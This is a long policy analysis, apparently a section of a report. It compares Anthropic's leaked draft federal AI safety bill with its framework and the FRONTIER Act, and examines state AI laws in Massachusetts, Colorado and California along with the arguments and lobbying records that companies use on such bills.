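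Amodei has since asked for more regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported on December 1 that he had again urged federal rules for all frontier companies, and that the response outside Anthropic was cold. In his post on X, he committed Anthropic to supporting mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, and waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors. He also said federal law should serve mainly as a floor, and conceded that a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill had preempted state laws too broadly.

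The Massachusetts bill is still unfinished. On July 8 the House voted 148 to 2 for its own version, which has no rules for frontier AI. On July 30 the two chambers appointed six negotiators, including Finegold, to agree on a single text (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). New rules allow lawmakers to vote on such compromises after the old July 31 deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

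As of December 3, the talks were stuck. The House's chief negotiator said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills under negotiation, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic. Both chambers must pass a final text by January 5, 2027, and Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would then have to approve it. If the chambers miss the deadline, the bill will lapse, including its evaluation requirement.

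## What does a company's own draft bill show about its support?

A company that writes a bill has to settle questions that a general endorsement leaves open. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for governments to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous AI deployments. A law could grant that authority by letting an official stop a model with a signed order, or by requiring the official to persuade a judge first. A company drafting the bill has to choose an approach and specify which companies have duties, who checks them, and which state laws the bill overrides. Anyone can then compare its text line by line with a rival bill.

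On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had backed stricter state bills than its main competitors had, yet safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than a bill already before the House.

### Three texts to compare

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* to tell governments, mainly Congress, what to require of the largest developers. A useful comparison is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the bill grew out of their broader June discussion draft, which also covered subjects such as workforce development. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page shows the bill pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

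Anthropic's draft was less finished. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page document, last edited on September 29, in which the findings section was empty and the penalty amounts were bracketed or blank. It had no sponsor, so it was not yet a concrete bill. The draft did not name Anthropic, and Rijo could not confirm who wrote it. But Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, soon acknowledged that the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices.

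*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) give further details of the draft's terms. The table compares those terms with Anthropic's framework and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (September) |
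|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company size | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending; heavier duties above $5 billion and $10 billion | A $500 million revenue test |
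| Evaluators | Published standards, possibly licenses and random assignment | Commerce Department licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Evaluations | Regular, with company risk reports every six months | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | The Commerce Secretary issues an order | Commerce asks a federal court for an order |
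| State laws | Displaced narrowly, and only by an equally strong federal law | Frontier AI laws displaced | Frontier AI laws displaced, and states barred from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

### Which companies and which risks

Anthropic's draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act on compute, since it would have covered models trained with a tenth as much. The financial thresholds can matter more. A hypothetical company with $600 million in annual revenue and $3 billion in annual AI spending would not count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act, because its three-year totals of $1.8 billion and $9 billion are too low. It would owe only an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework, much like the Illinois audit. It would meet the revenue threshold in Anthropic's draft. If the evaluation duty depends on that threshold, as Rijo's summary implies, the company would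 need outside evaluations every 180 days.

A company with little revenue could get the opposite result, so neither approach is stricter for every company. A developer that earns $30 million a year and spends $900 million on AI would need the annual audit under the FRONTIER Act if its model were large enough, but its revenue would be far below the draft's threshold.

The FRONTIER Act also lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. Anthropic had warned in its framework that dangerous models may become cheaper to train. If they do, a threshold that can only rise would miss more of them every year.

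Both bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some critics thought this threshold was too high. Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken it from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider it. The criticism is reasonable, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act.

The two bills differ more in what could cause the catastrophe. Stanciuc lists bioweapons, cyberattacks and a model escaping its developer's control as dangers that could justify blocking a model under the draft. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that, without human oversight, do things that would be crimes such as murder or extortion if a person did them. But Hashim, otherwise very critical, credits the draft with better rules on company security and ways of handling containment failures and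 the automation of AI research.

### Who checks the models

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would also hire its own evaluator. But the evaluator would need a license from the Commerce Department, which would first have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and had an adequate plan for assessing models. The department would have to revoke the license if models the evaluator had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the evaluator had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. A lenient evaluator could therefore lose its business, which matters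 because the bill would protect licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes.

In its June framework, Anthropic had warned of the danger Bullock described, which it called "evaluator shopping". It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also proposed publishing standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared policy proposals from five companies in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found that Anthropic's had the most detail on keeping assessors independent.

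According to Hashim, the draft would never have let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators. This is the clearest case of the draft being weaker than the policy it was meant to enact, because Anthropic had recommended standards more firmly than licensing. It had presented licensing only as something to explore, so leaving it out broke no promise.

The law Anthropic drafted would also have been hard to update because, without rulemaking, only Congress could have strengthened its rules. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require the department to review its safety framework requirements at least once a year. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises that bill for relying on licensed evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

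### Who can stop a model

The draft's procedure for blocking a model drew the angriest criticism. It would have worked in four steps:

1. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
2. The department would petition a federal court in Washington and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous.
3. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
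4. If the department won, the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days.

The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour deadline for evaluators, but the Commerce Secretary could then issue an emergency order without going to court first. The order would bind the developer on receipt, and could stop the company from developing the model or using it internally, as well as from releasing it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use. A judge would have been unlikely to overlook the second harm, because the department had to show a risk of catastrophe to get an order. Still, mentioning only the harm from blocking a model would have given the developer an extra argument in every case.

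Cimino defended the procedure as a balance. He said courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government never uses the power. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy closely, rejected the comparison to workplace safety law. He argued that the harm from a workplace accident is limited, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. He added that even under workplace safety law, the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer.

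Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved, because the administration had put export controls on the company in June without any AI safety statute. Hashim thinks the draft was clearly written by a company protecting itself from a capricious government. Mowshowitz says "Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

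They are probably right about the motive, but the fear was not unreasonable, and a power that officials can abuse against one company is a problem for the public too. Anthropic's own framework included a suggested compromise, in which the government might impose a temporary restriction in an emergency that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. That would have met most of Mowshowitz's objection and kept a judge involved.

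Amodei gave another argument for courts in the December reply that 凤凰网 translated. He said an agency with unlimited discretion over releases never has to follow a rigorous procedure and may approve models too easily, while one that must justify its decisions to a court tends to be stricter in practice.

This argument is plausible for routine approvals, where an agency under pressure from companies may approve models with little scrutiny. It is less convincing for emergencies, because delay may be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act also limits the Secretary's discretion. A final order would need a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons, along with a technical assessment if the Secretary had already published relevant methods.

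### Which state laws would go

The draft would have displaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. Hashim names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws it would preempt. States would have kept their laws on child safety, privacy, civil rights and consumer protection. Cimino said that whistleblower laws and ordinary liability law would also survive, and that where the text was ambiguous, it favored the states.

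Hashim finds the FRONTIER Act broadly similar to Anthropic's draft on these points. The Act's supporters also want to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Rep. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, praised its "clear, uniform" standards in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than under existing law to get a court to restrict a dangerous model.

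Cimino answered that the draft would leave the federal government's national security powers and export controls in place. But Stanciuc reports that the draft would have barred any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Both statements could be true only if the draft made an exception for those powers. Cimino also didn't address Calvin's other worry, that the states would lose their powers.

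In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not displace state laws without a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's own framework. Its draft bill arguably failed that test because it had no licensed evaluators, no federal standards for them and no way to block a model without a court. However, the framework had offered some of those measures only as options. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because of the state laws it would displace.

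The draft also conflicted with Anthropic's position in Massachusetts, because the company was supporting the state's evaluation requirement while circulating federal language that would displace such rules. The federal draft would have required evaluations less often than the Massachusetts bill and, unlike that bill, made no provision for evaluator standards, so it did not fit a strategy of supporting a state law now and a stronger federal one later.

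Cimino said the draft included preemption partly to win votes, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He promised to address critics' objections by revising the company's text so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a lab can shut down its models. He made this promise only after the draft had leaked.

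### Did the draft represent Anthropic's position?

Cimino said the draft translated the framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see what it would look like as a bill. He defended most of the draft's provisions on their merits.

In December, Amodei gave the same account of the draft's origin but distanced himself more from the text. He said he had told his team to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious about its framework. By his account, the draft was only ever one part of AI safety legislation that many legislators would assemble over time. He thought Anthropic had erred by making the draft look like a finished bill and by writing the preemption clause too broadly.

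Amodei also said he had not read the draft. He said that if Anthropic had been making a major effort to pass it, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with lawmakers in Washington, the sort of work he says he did on SB 1047.

This account is believable, and the blanks and brackets support it. But it weakens the draft as evidence of both Anthropic's commitment and its faults. If the company was not seriously trying to pass the draft, it cannot count it as comparable effort for a bill that could pass. The congressional offices that received the draft also had no obvious way to know that the chief executive had not read it. Mowshowitz pointed out that lawmakers take a circulated bill as a statement of what the company is asking for, and that it can become the starting point for their own work. A preemption clause that Anthropic did not fully intend could have ended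 up in someone else's bill.

Amodei had already replied to Calvin in October. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but asked people to weigh that against things the company had done to its own disadvantage, such as supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular. That request is fair, and SB 53 is better evidence than the draft of what Anthropic will accept, because it became law and now binds the company.

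### Proposals that stop short of a bill

The other large developers have also published proposals, but these don't answer the hardest questions. Pielemeier and colleagues looked at major policy statements from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, or FARO, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. A developer would self-certify a "significantly more capable" model to FARO before releasing it. Established audit firms would check the developer once a year, at first mainly on whether it had followed its own process. A bill based on this plan would have to define "significantly more capable" and settle what happens when a company certifies a model that turns out to be dangerous. Google presents the scheme as certification instead of a government power to block releases, so FARO might be unable to stop a release.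 Google asked for preemption in March 2025 but takes no explicit position on it in this proposal.

OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism" would build a national standard out of state laws. Each state would require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits, and CAISI would become the federal government's main testing body. Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a proposal OpenAI published in June and finds that the evaluator in that proposal cannot block a deployment. The institute adds that most of what the system needs to work does not exist yet, and that OpenAI leaves much of it for policymakers to build.

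OpenAI's plan also doesn't specify which state's law the others should copy, the main question in Massachusetts. A full draft from OpenAI would have to specify how strict the eventual national standard should be and when it would replace the state laws leading up to it.

Meta is clearer about what it opposes. In *The Future Is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg rejects review before release and argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He instead offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Pielemeier and colleagues found no mention of outside audits.

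A refusal like this can be more informative than a vague endorsement. If Meta opposes a bill that makes companies wait for approval, its opposition is consistent with its own proposal. But the proposal leaves unclear what officials could do if they found a serious danger in a partly trained model. It also leaves unclear Meta's view of the FRONTIER Act, which would require regular assessments and allow emergency orders but would not make every release wait for approval.

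Microsoft's main proposal, from 2023, is in some ways the strictest. It called for a new regulator to license the most capable models before deployment, and to license the data centers that train them. But Altman also called for licensing that year, and OpenAI later took a different position. Without newer text from Microsoft, its paper is weak evidence of what the company would support now.

### What drafting can prove

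Anthropic's draft shows that its policy staff were willing to propose outside evaluations, incident reports and court power to suspend a model, in enough detail for critics to find the weak points. Neither Google's certification plan nor OpenAI's state plan has been through that kind of comparison. The more specific complaints about Anthropic's proposal therefore don't show that it supports regulation less than Google or OpenAI does.

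But a company can draft a bill to get a lenient one, as Amazon did with Virginia's privacy law. And a company that mainly wanted to escape state laws might accept moderate federal duties in exchange for preemption, so a draft that combines the two doesn't show which the company wanted more. Its conduct on state bills is better evidence of that. Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the Massachusetts requirement, which impose duties without displacing any other state's laws.

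The reaction to the draft may make other companies less willing to write one. Amodei says he is not sure Anthropic will draft legislative language again. He says an informal framework that legislators could use in their own bills might work better. On November 30, he published an essay with five principles for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Principles are easier to defend than clauses, and they leave a company more room to object later that a particular bill applied them badly.

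Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have called for an AI bill. Anthropic may then have less reason to offer preemption in exchange for votes. Amodei has said the company will support state and federal bills or seek to amend them, depending on how well they fit its principles. So its position letters on those bills will show how much of the September draft it still wants.

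## Which objections do companies raise, and when is each one sound?

Most of the objections in companies' position letters predate the companies. *The Book of Fallacies*, published in 1824 from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's unfinished papers, describes the bad arguments that politicians use against reform. Its "fallacies of delay" include the procrastinator's argument: "Wait a little, this is not the time." The speaker claims to like the measure and offers no proof that it is too early. Bentham thought that anyone who opposed removing a nuisance on the first day would, if he dared, oppose removing it on any later day.

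Bentham also describes "artful diversion", in which an opponent asks why lawmakers are not working on something else. In mock instructions, he tells the opponent to propose an irrelevant measure if possible, because a relevant one might pass and do some good. (The National Association of Manufacturers took that risk with the Byrnes plan, which became part of Medicare.) If only a relevant measure will do, Bentham's opponent should announce it for the next session and then introduce it just as that session closes.

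Cornford's satirical guide to university politics, *Microcosmographia Academica* (1908), calls the same excuse the Principle of Unripe Time. He adds that time has "a trick of going rotten before it is ripe". He also mocks the fear of setting a precedent, which implies that "nothing should ever be done for the first time".

An argument that people use to stall can still be correct. Bentham allowed that a supporter of reform might advise waiting until the public understood the problem, and that proposing a different measure was fair if the first would block a better one. He also thought it absurd to reject a good measure because of its author's motives, which nobody can see. Likewise, a company's objection that a definition is vague can be sound even if the company wants to save money.

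Companies' objections to bills mostly fall into four groups.

| Objection | When it is sound | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The bill is premature | The duty depends on knowledge nobody has yet, and waiting does little harm | A later start date |
| It is badly drafted | The text covers conduct its sponsors did not mean to cover, or nobody can tell what it covers | Different wording |
| It belongs to another level of government | State rules conflict, or the work needs powers that states lack | A national standard |
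| It would harm innovation or competitiveness | The cost and delay outweigh the harm prevented | Lighter duties, or exemptions |

### The bill is premature

This objection is strongest when a law would require something nobody knows how to do. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 on August 15, 2024. Four days later two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), told the speaker of the state Assembly that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem. They wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped".

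If there were no reliable benchmarks for safety, that was a good reason not to make developers certify that a model was safe, but not a reason to delay protection for employees who report dangers, which requires no benchmark. Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's whistleblower protections and its plan for public computing research, and called its public reporting requirements a positive change. A company that calls a whole bill premature should be able to say which duties depend on the missing knowledge.

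Some lawmakers have come to share companies' concerns about timing after passing a law. In May 2026 the European Union's institutions agreed to delay putting the AI Act into effect, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). They had written the act, so the delay is some evidence that complaints about its timing had a basis, though they may also have simply given in to those complaints.

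Whether to wait for standards also depends on how much harm the rule would prevent in the meantime. As a hypothetical example, a testing duty might cost companies $14 million a year now, while testers improvise, and $4 million a year once standards exist in two years. If the duty would prevent $10 million of harm a year, starting now would produce a net loss of $4 million a year, so waiting is better. If it would prevent $30 million of harm a year, waiting would forgo a net benefit of $16 million a year. A company that objects only that standards are immature has not accounted for the harm that waiting would allow.

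Even when waiting is right, lawmakers can pass the bill now and have its requirements take effect in two years. This gives companies as much time to prepare as defeating the bill would. But it also gives opponents two more years to change the law, as happened in Colorado.

### The bill is badly drafted

A drafting fault is normally a reason to amend a bill. It justifies rejection only if lawmakers refuse to fix it or have run out of time. Bentham's book on fallacies includes a chapter headed "Rejection instead of Amendment".

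Colorado passed its AI Act, SB 205, in May 2024. The law aimed to reduce discrimination, intentional or not, when organizations use AI to make "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing and other services. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, sent Governor Jared Polis a letter of objections, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. The association said that the definition of AI could describe all software. It also objected that consumers would have no way of knowing whether discrimination caused a decision against them, so they could appeal any decision they disliked.

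Anyone could check these complaints against the text, and lawmakers could fix them by changing it. Polis shared some of the concern. According to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*, he signed the bill "with reservations", complained of a "complex compliance regime" and urged lawmakers to improve the law before it took effect in February 2026. Within a month Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, had signed a public letter promising changes, including a narrower definition of AI. The sponsor's agreement to rewrite the central definition shows that the companies had identified a real problem.

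Colorado's law was also too lenient in some ways. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that its enforcement was weak, its exemption for small businesses too broad, and its protection for trade secrets wide enough for companies "to make mischief". Scherer also said that the bill originated in model legislation written by an HR technology company. Workday, which sells HR software, welcomed the law. It said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut, whose bill influenced Colorado's, but not with Colorado lawmakers.

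Colorado lawmakers failed to agree on changes to the law in their regular 2025 session, so Governor Polis added it to the agenda of a special session that August. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Senator Rodriguez's bill would have cut back the disclosures that companies found most burdensome. But a late amendment would have made AI developers and the businesses using their systems jointly liable, so an injured person could recover full damages from either. Business and technology groups rejected the deal, and lawmakers instead postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

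Representative Brianna Titone, who had cosponsored the compromise, said that big technology companies "do not want any liability", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The Colorado Chamber of Commerce said the amendment would have given Colorado a liability system that no other state had, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. By this point the companies understood the liability rule and objected to its substance, not its drafting. Groups representing school boards and school executives also asked for more time, saying that they could not afford to comply by February.

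Kiowa County Press' *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law* reports that a working group appointed by Polis agreed unanimously on a new framework in March 2026. Its members came from the technology industry, other businesses, labor and the law. The legislature passed the framework as SB 189, by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and moved the start date again, to January 2027. The Colorado Sun (2026) called this "watering down" the law. The changes below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) and Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* (2026).

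| 2024 law | 2026 replacement | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Covers "high-risk" artificial intelligence | Covers automated tools that "materially influence" a consequential decision | Drafting |
| Consumers can appeal adverse decisions | Consumers can correct wrong data and, in some cases, get a human review | Some of each |
| Companies must take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Removed | Policy |
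| Businesses using AI must run risk programs and assess its impact | Removed | Policy |
| Companies must explain how their systems work | Removed | Policy |

The new definition addresses the technology association's 2024 complaint, but the deletions go much further. The association had called many of the law's requirements vague, and lawmakers can clarify a vague duty without removing it. The drafting objections were sound, but they also gave people who wanted a weaker law a chance to cut it back.

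The result is mixed for consumers. A coalition of labor and consumer groups called SB 189 "a good first step", and Rodriguez conceded that the 2024 law had been "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). But neither law has yet given Coloradans any protection, more than two years after Polis signed the first one.

### Could SB 1047 have sent developers to jail?

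Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, made a much weaker objection to the drafting of SB 1047. It organized a letter warning that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

The claim had a factual basis. The version of the bill on LegiScan's *Bill Text* page would have required developers to certify their compliance "under penalty of perjury" to a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, points out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that perjury can bring up to four years in prison in California.

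But a court can convict someone of perjury only if they willfully say something is true while knowing it is false, as Brookings explains. A developer who tested a model honestly and missed a danger would not have committed perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the jail claim "categorically false" in a reply published by SafeSecureAI (2024).

Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* makes a better argument. It reads the bill as letting the Frontier Model Division write the jury instructions for these perjury cases. A regulator would then have helped define what counts as lying about a model, even though nobody can prove that a model can't be misused. Prosecutors would still have had to show that the developer knew the certificate was false, but the objection identified a specific power that lawmakers could remove.

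Objections to SB 1047's criminal penalties no longer applied after the bill was amended in August 2024. The amended bill had only civil violations, according to *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported it. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. The remaining fines were up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to Pillsbury. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the maximum fine for the cheapest of them would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

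Fines of that size give a large developer good reason to want precise wording. But most of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter were not going to train a $100 million model, and they could have received the jail sentence they feared only if they had lied deliberately.

### The bill belongs to another level of government

National rules make the most sense when a product is the same everywhere and the states' rules for it conflict. A frontier model is the same in Denver as in Boston. A national government can also share classified information with its testers and negotiate with other countries. But if the states' rules differ without conflicting, a company can often satisfy them all by following the strictest one, which costs money but is still possible.

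ITIF, the think tank that faulted the ADPPA draft on preemption, estimated in 2022 that fifty state privacy laws could cost $1 trillion over ten years, counting only the costs to businesses outside the state that passed each law. That is $100 billion a year, or an average of $2 billion a year for each law.

The total assumes that every state passes a comprehensive law, but by 2026, 22 had done so. If every law cost the same, those 22 would cost $44 billion a year. This is only a rough guide because states differ so much in size.

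How much of the work a company must repeat for each state also matters. Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cites an estimate that California rules on automated decisions, similar to Colorado's 2024 law, would cost a company about $20,000 in the first year, and asks readers to imagine adding more states. If fifty such laws had nothing in common, a company operating under all of them would pay $1 million. If each additional state took only a tenth of the work of the first, the company would pay $118,000. Many state privacy laws share Virginia's text, so the second assumption is probably more realistic for privacy.

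The $1 trillion figure also leaves out whatever consumers gain from the laws. A national privacy law would have compliance costs of its own, so passing one would save less than the full amount.

The case for preempting state laws is that one rule is better than fifty, which doesn't support banning state laws without setting a national standard. In his 2024 signing letter, Colorado Governor Jared Polis asked Congress for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would preempt varied state burdens, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. He later supported the proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws, which included no such approach. Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed the bar, according to EPIC.

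In some industries, no rules may be better than fifty bad ones, but that is an objection to regulation itself, whoever makes the rules, and it needs evidence that the rules do more harm than good. A short pause on state laws is easier to defend if Congress is close to passing a standard and the pause ends on a fixed date, because states could then act if Congress failed.

### The bill would harm innovation or competitiveness

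The objection that a bill will deter innovation is hard to test, because nobody can count the products that a law prevents. Companies raised it repeatedly against SB 1047. The Markup (2024) reported that Google told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world’s least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and that Meta said it would deter innovation. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, called Wiener's intentions laudable but predicted that the bill would reduce investment and weaken the United States' position.

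Such a prediction can come true only if complying with the law takes a lot of money or time, and if companies either can escape the law or would lose business to rivals who can. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied to the objection about burden that the risk assessments SB 1047 would have required broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. If so, most of the added burden would have come from the legal consequences of doing the assessments badly.

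In May 2023, Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the European Union over the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to do so. Lawmakers had not changed the act in those two days. OpenAI probably never found leaving attractive, because it would have had to give up its customers across the EU to avoid the cost of compliance.

In Altman's defense, he spoke of leaving only if OpenAI tried to comply and failed, and the European Parliament soon adopted a lighter set of duties for general-purpose models. The episode is also weak evidence about companies with less to lose. A startup with three customers in a state could drop them with little loss. In Colorado, Jonathan Singer of the Boulder Chamber said that some businesses were pausing expansions or considering moves to other states, The Sum & Substance reported. A company that moved its office but kept doing business in Colorado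 would still have been subject to the 2024 law, though moving jobs elsewhere would have left fewer of its hiring decisions covered.

Companies also say that regulation would help China overtake the United States. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this is true only under three assumptions:

- A lead gained by moving faster has to last. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.
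- Regulation has to slow companies down substantially. Abiri cites a 2017 review of environmental rules which found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- The extra speed has to make the country safer on balance. Abiri thinks it does the opposite, because weaker oversight makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone.

The first point could also support the opposite conclusion. If the gap is only two percent, a delay of a few months could be enough to lose the lead. Zuckerberg says roughly this about delaying a model by even a month. Abiri answers that a lead so easily lost isn't worth giving up safety rules to protect. People who think the first company to build a far more capable system will keep its advantage will not accept that, and past gaps cannot settle the question. The evidence on the second point is also indirect, since factories that install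 filters are not much like laboratories racing to release software.

Competitiveness is a reasonable argument for keeping reviews short and predictable, but a poor one against duties that take almost no time, such as protecting whistleblowers or publishing a safety policy.

### The same objections from outside the companies

Lofgren and Eshoo, who had no AI models to sell, argued in their August 2024 letter that SB 1047 was premature, dealt with a federal matter and would harm innovation. They did not object to its drafting and said the latest amendments had made it clearer. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They argued that California could not stop people in other states from publishing a model's weights, which Californians could then download. They also feared that the bill would discourage openly published models and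 strengthen the largest AI companies, an argument unlikely to have come from OpenAI.

Lofgren and Eshoo also thought that regulating AI was a job for Congress. They pointed out that they had fought to protect California's privacy laws from federal preemption, but they thought AI was different because it raised national and international questions, including competition with China.

This outside support helps the companies' case, but less than a list of names suggests, because the assessments were not all independent. According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, Nancy Pelosi cited the members of Congress when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI's letter then cited both Pelosi and the members. Lovely, who defends SB 1047, also accuses the members of making false claims about it.

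The signers' later actions are more informative. Representative Scott Peters, one of the eight who wrote to Newsom on August 15 to object to California's bill, sponsored the FRONTIER Act two years later. The act would put binding duties on AI developers and let a federal official halt a dangerous model.

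## What do lobbying records show, and what do they leave out?

Several episodes in this history became public only because someone leaked emails or a hidden camera recorded a lobbyist talking. Routine lobbying records reveal less, and none of the four main kinds reliably shows whether a company wants a particular bill to pass.

| Record | What it usually shows | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
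| Position letter | The side a group takes on one version of a bill, with reasons | Private requests to lawmakers; the views of an association's members |
| Lobbying disclosure | Who lobbied, on which bills, and total spending | The side taken; the amount spent on each bill |
| Consultation response | Views on a proposal or a list of options | Whether the respondent would back the final text |
| Election filing | Donors, sums, and the candidates they helped or attacked | The policy reason for the spending; the donors behind some nonprofits |

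The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and organizations that employ lobbyists to file quarterly reports. These filers list their lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and a total dollar amount. They do not have to disclose which side they took or how much of the total went to any one bill. A company that lobbied to strengthen a bill could therefore file almost the same report as one that lobbied to defeat it.

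### Two chatbot bills in California

California's filings have similar gaps, as a 2025 fight over AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support, showed. Lawsuits had alleged that chatbots from OpenAI, Meta and others helped young users take their own lives or engaged them in sexual role play. In September the legislature passed two bills in response. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) traced the lobbying on both.

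AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm. SB 243, a milder bill, required companies to tell users that a chatbot was not human if they might mistake it for a person, to keep a protocol for users at risk of suicide, and to take reasonable measures against sexual content involving minors.

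Technology associations at first opposed both bills. After lawmakers dropped third-party audits from SB 243, delayed some of its requirements and exempted products such as video games, several of the associations came to support it as an alternative to AB 1064. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the state's pediatricians withdrew their support for SB 243 just before the final vote. A list of the bill's supporters in September would therefore have looked very different from one made a few months earlier.

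| Group | AB 1064 | SB 243, final version | Lobbying on all California bills, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Called it "workable" | Nearly $200,000 |
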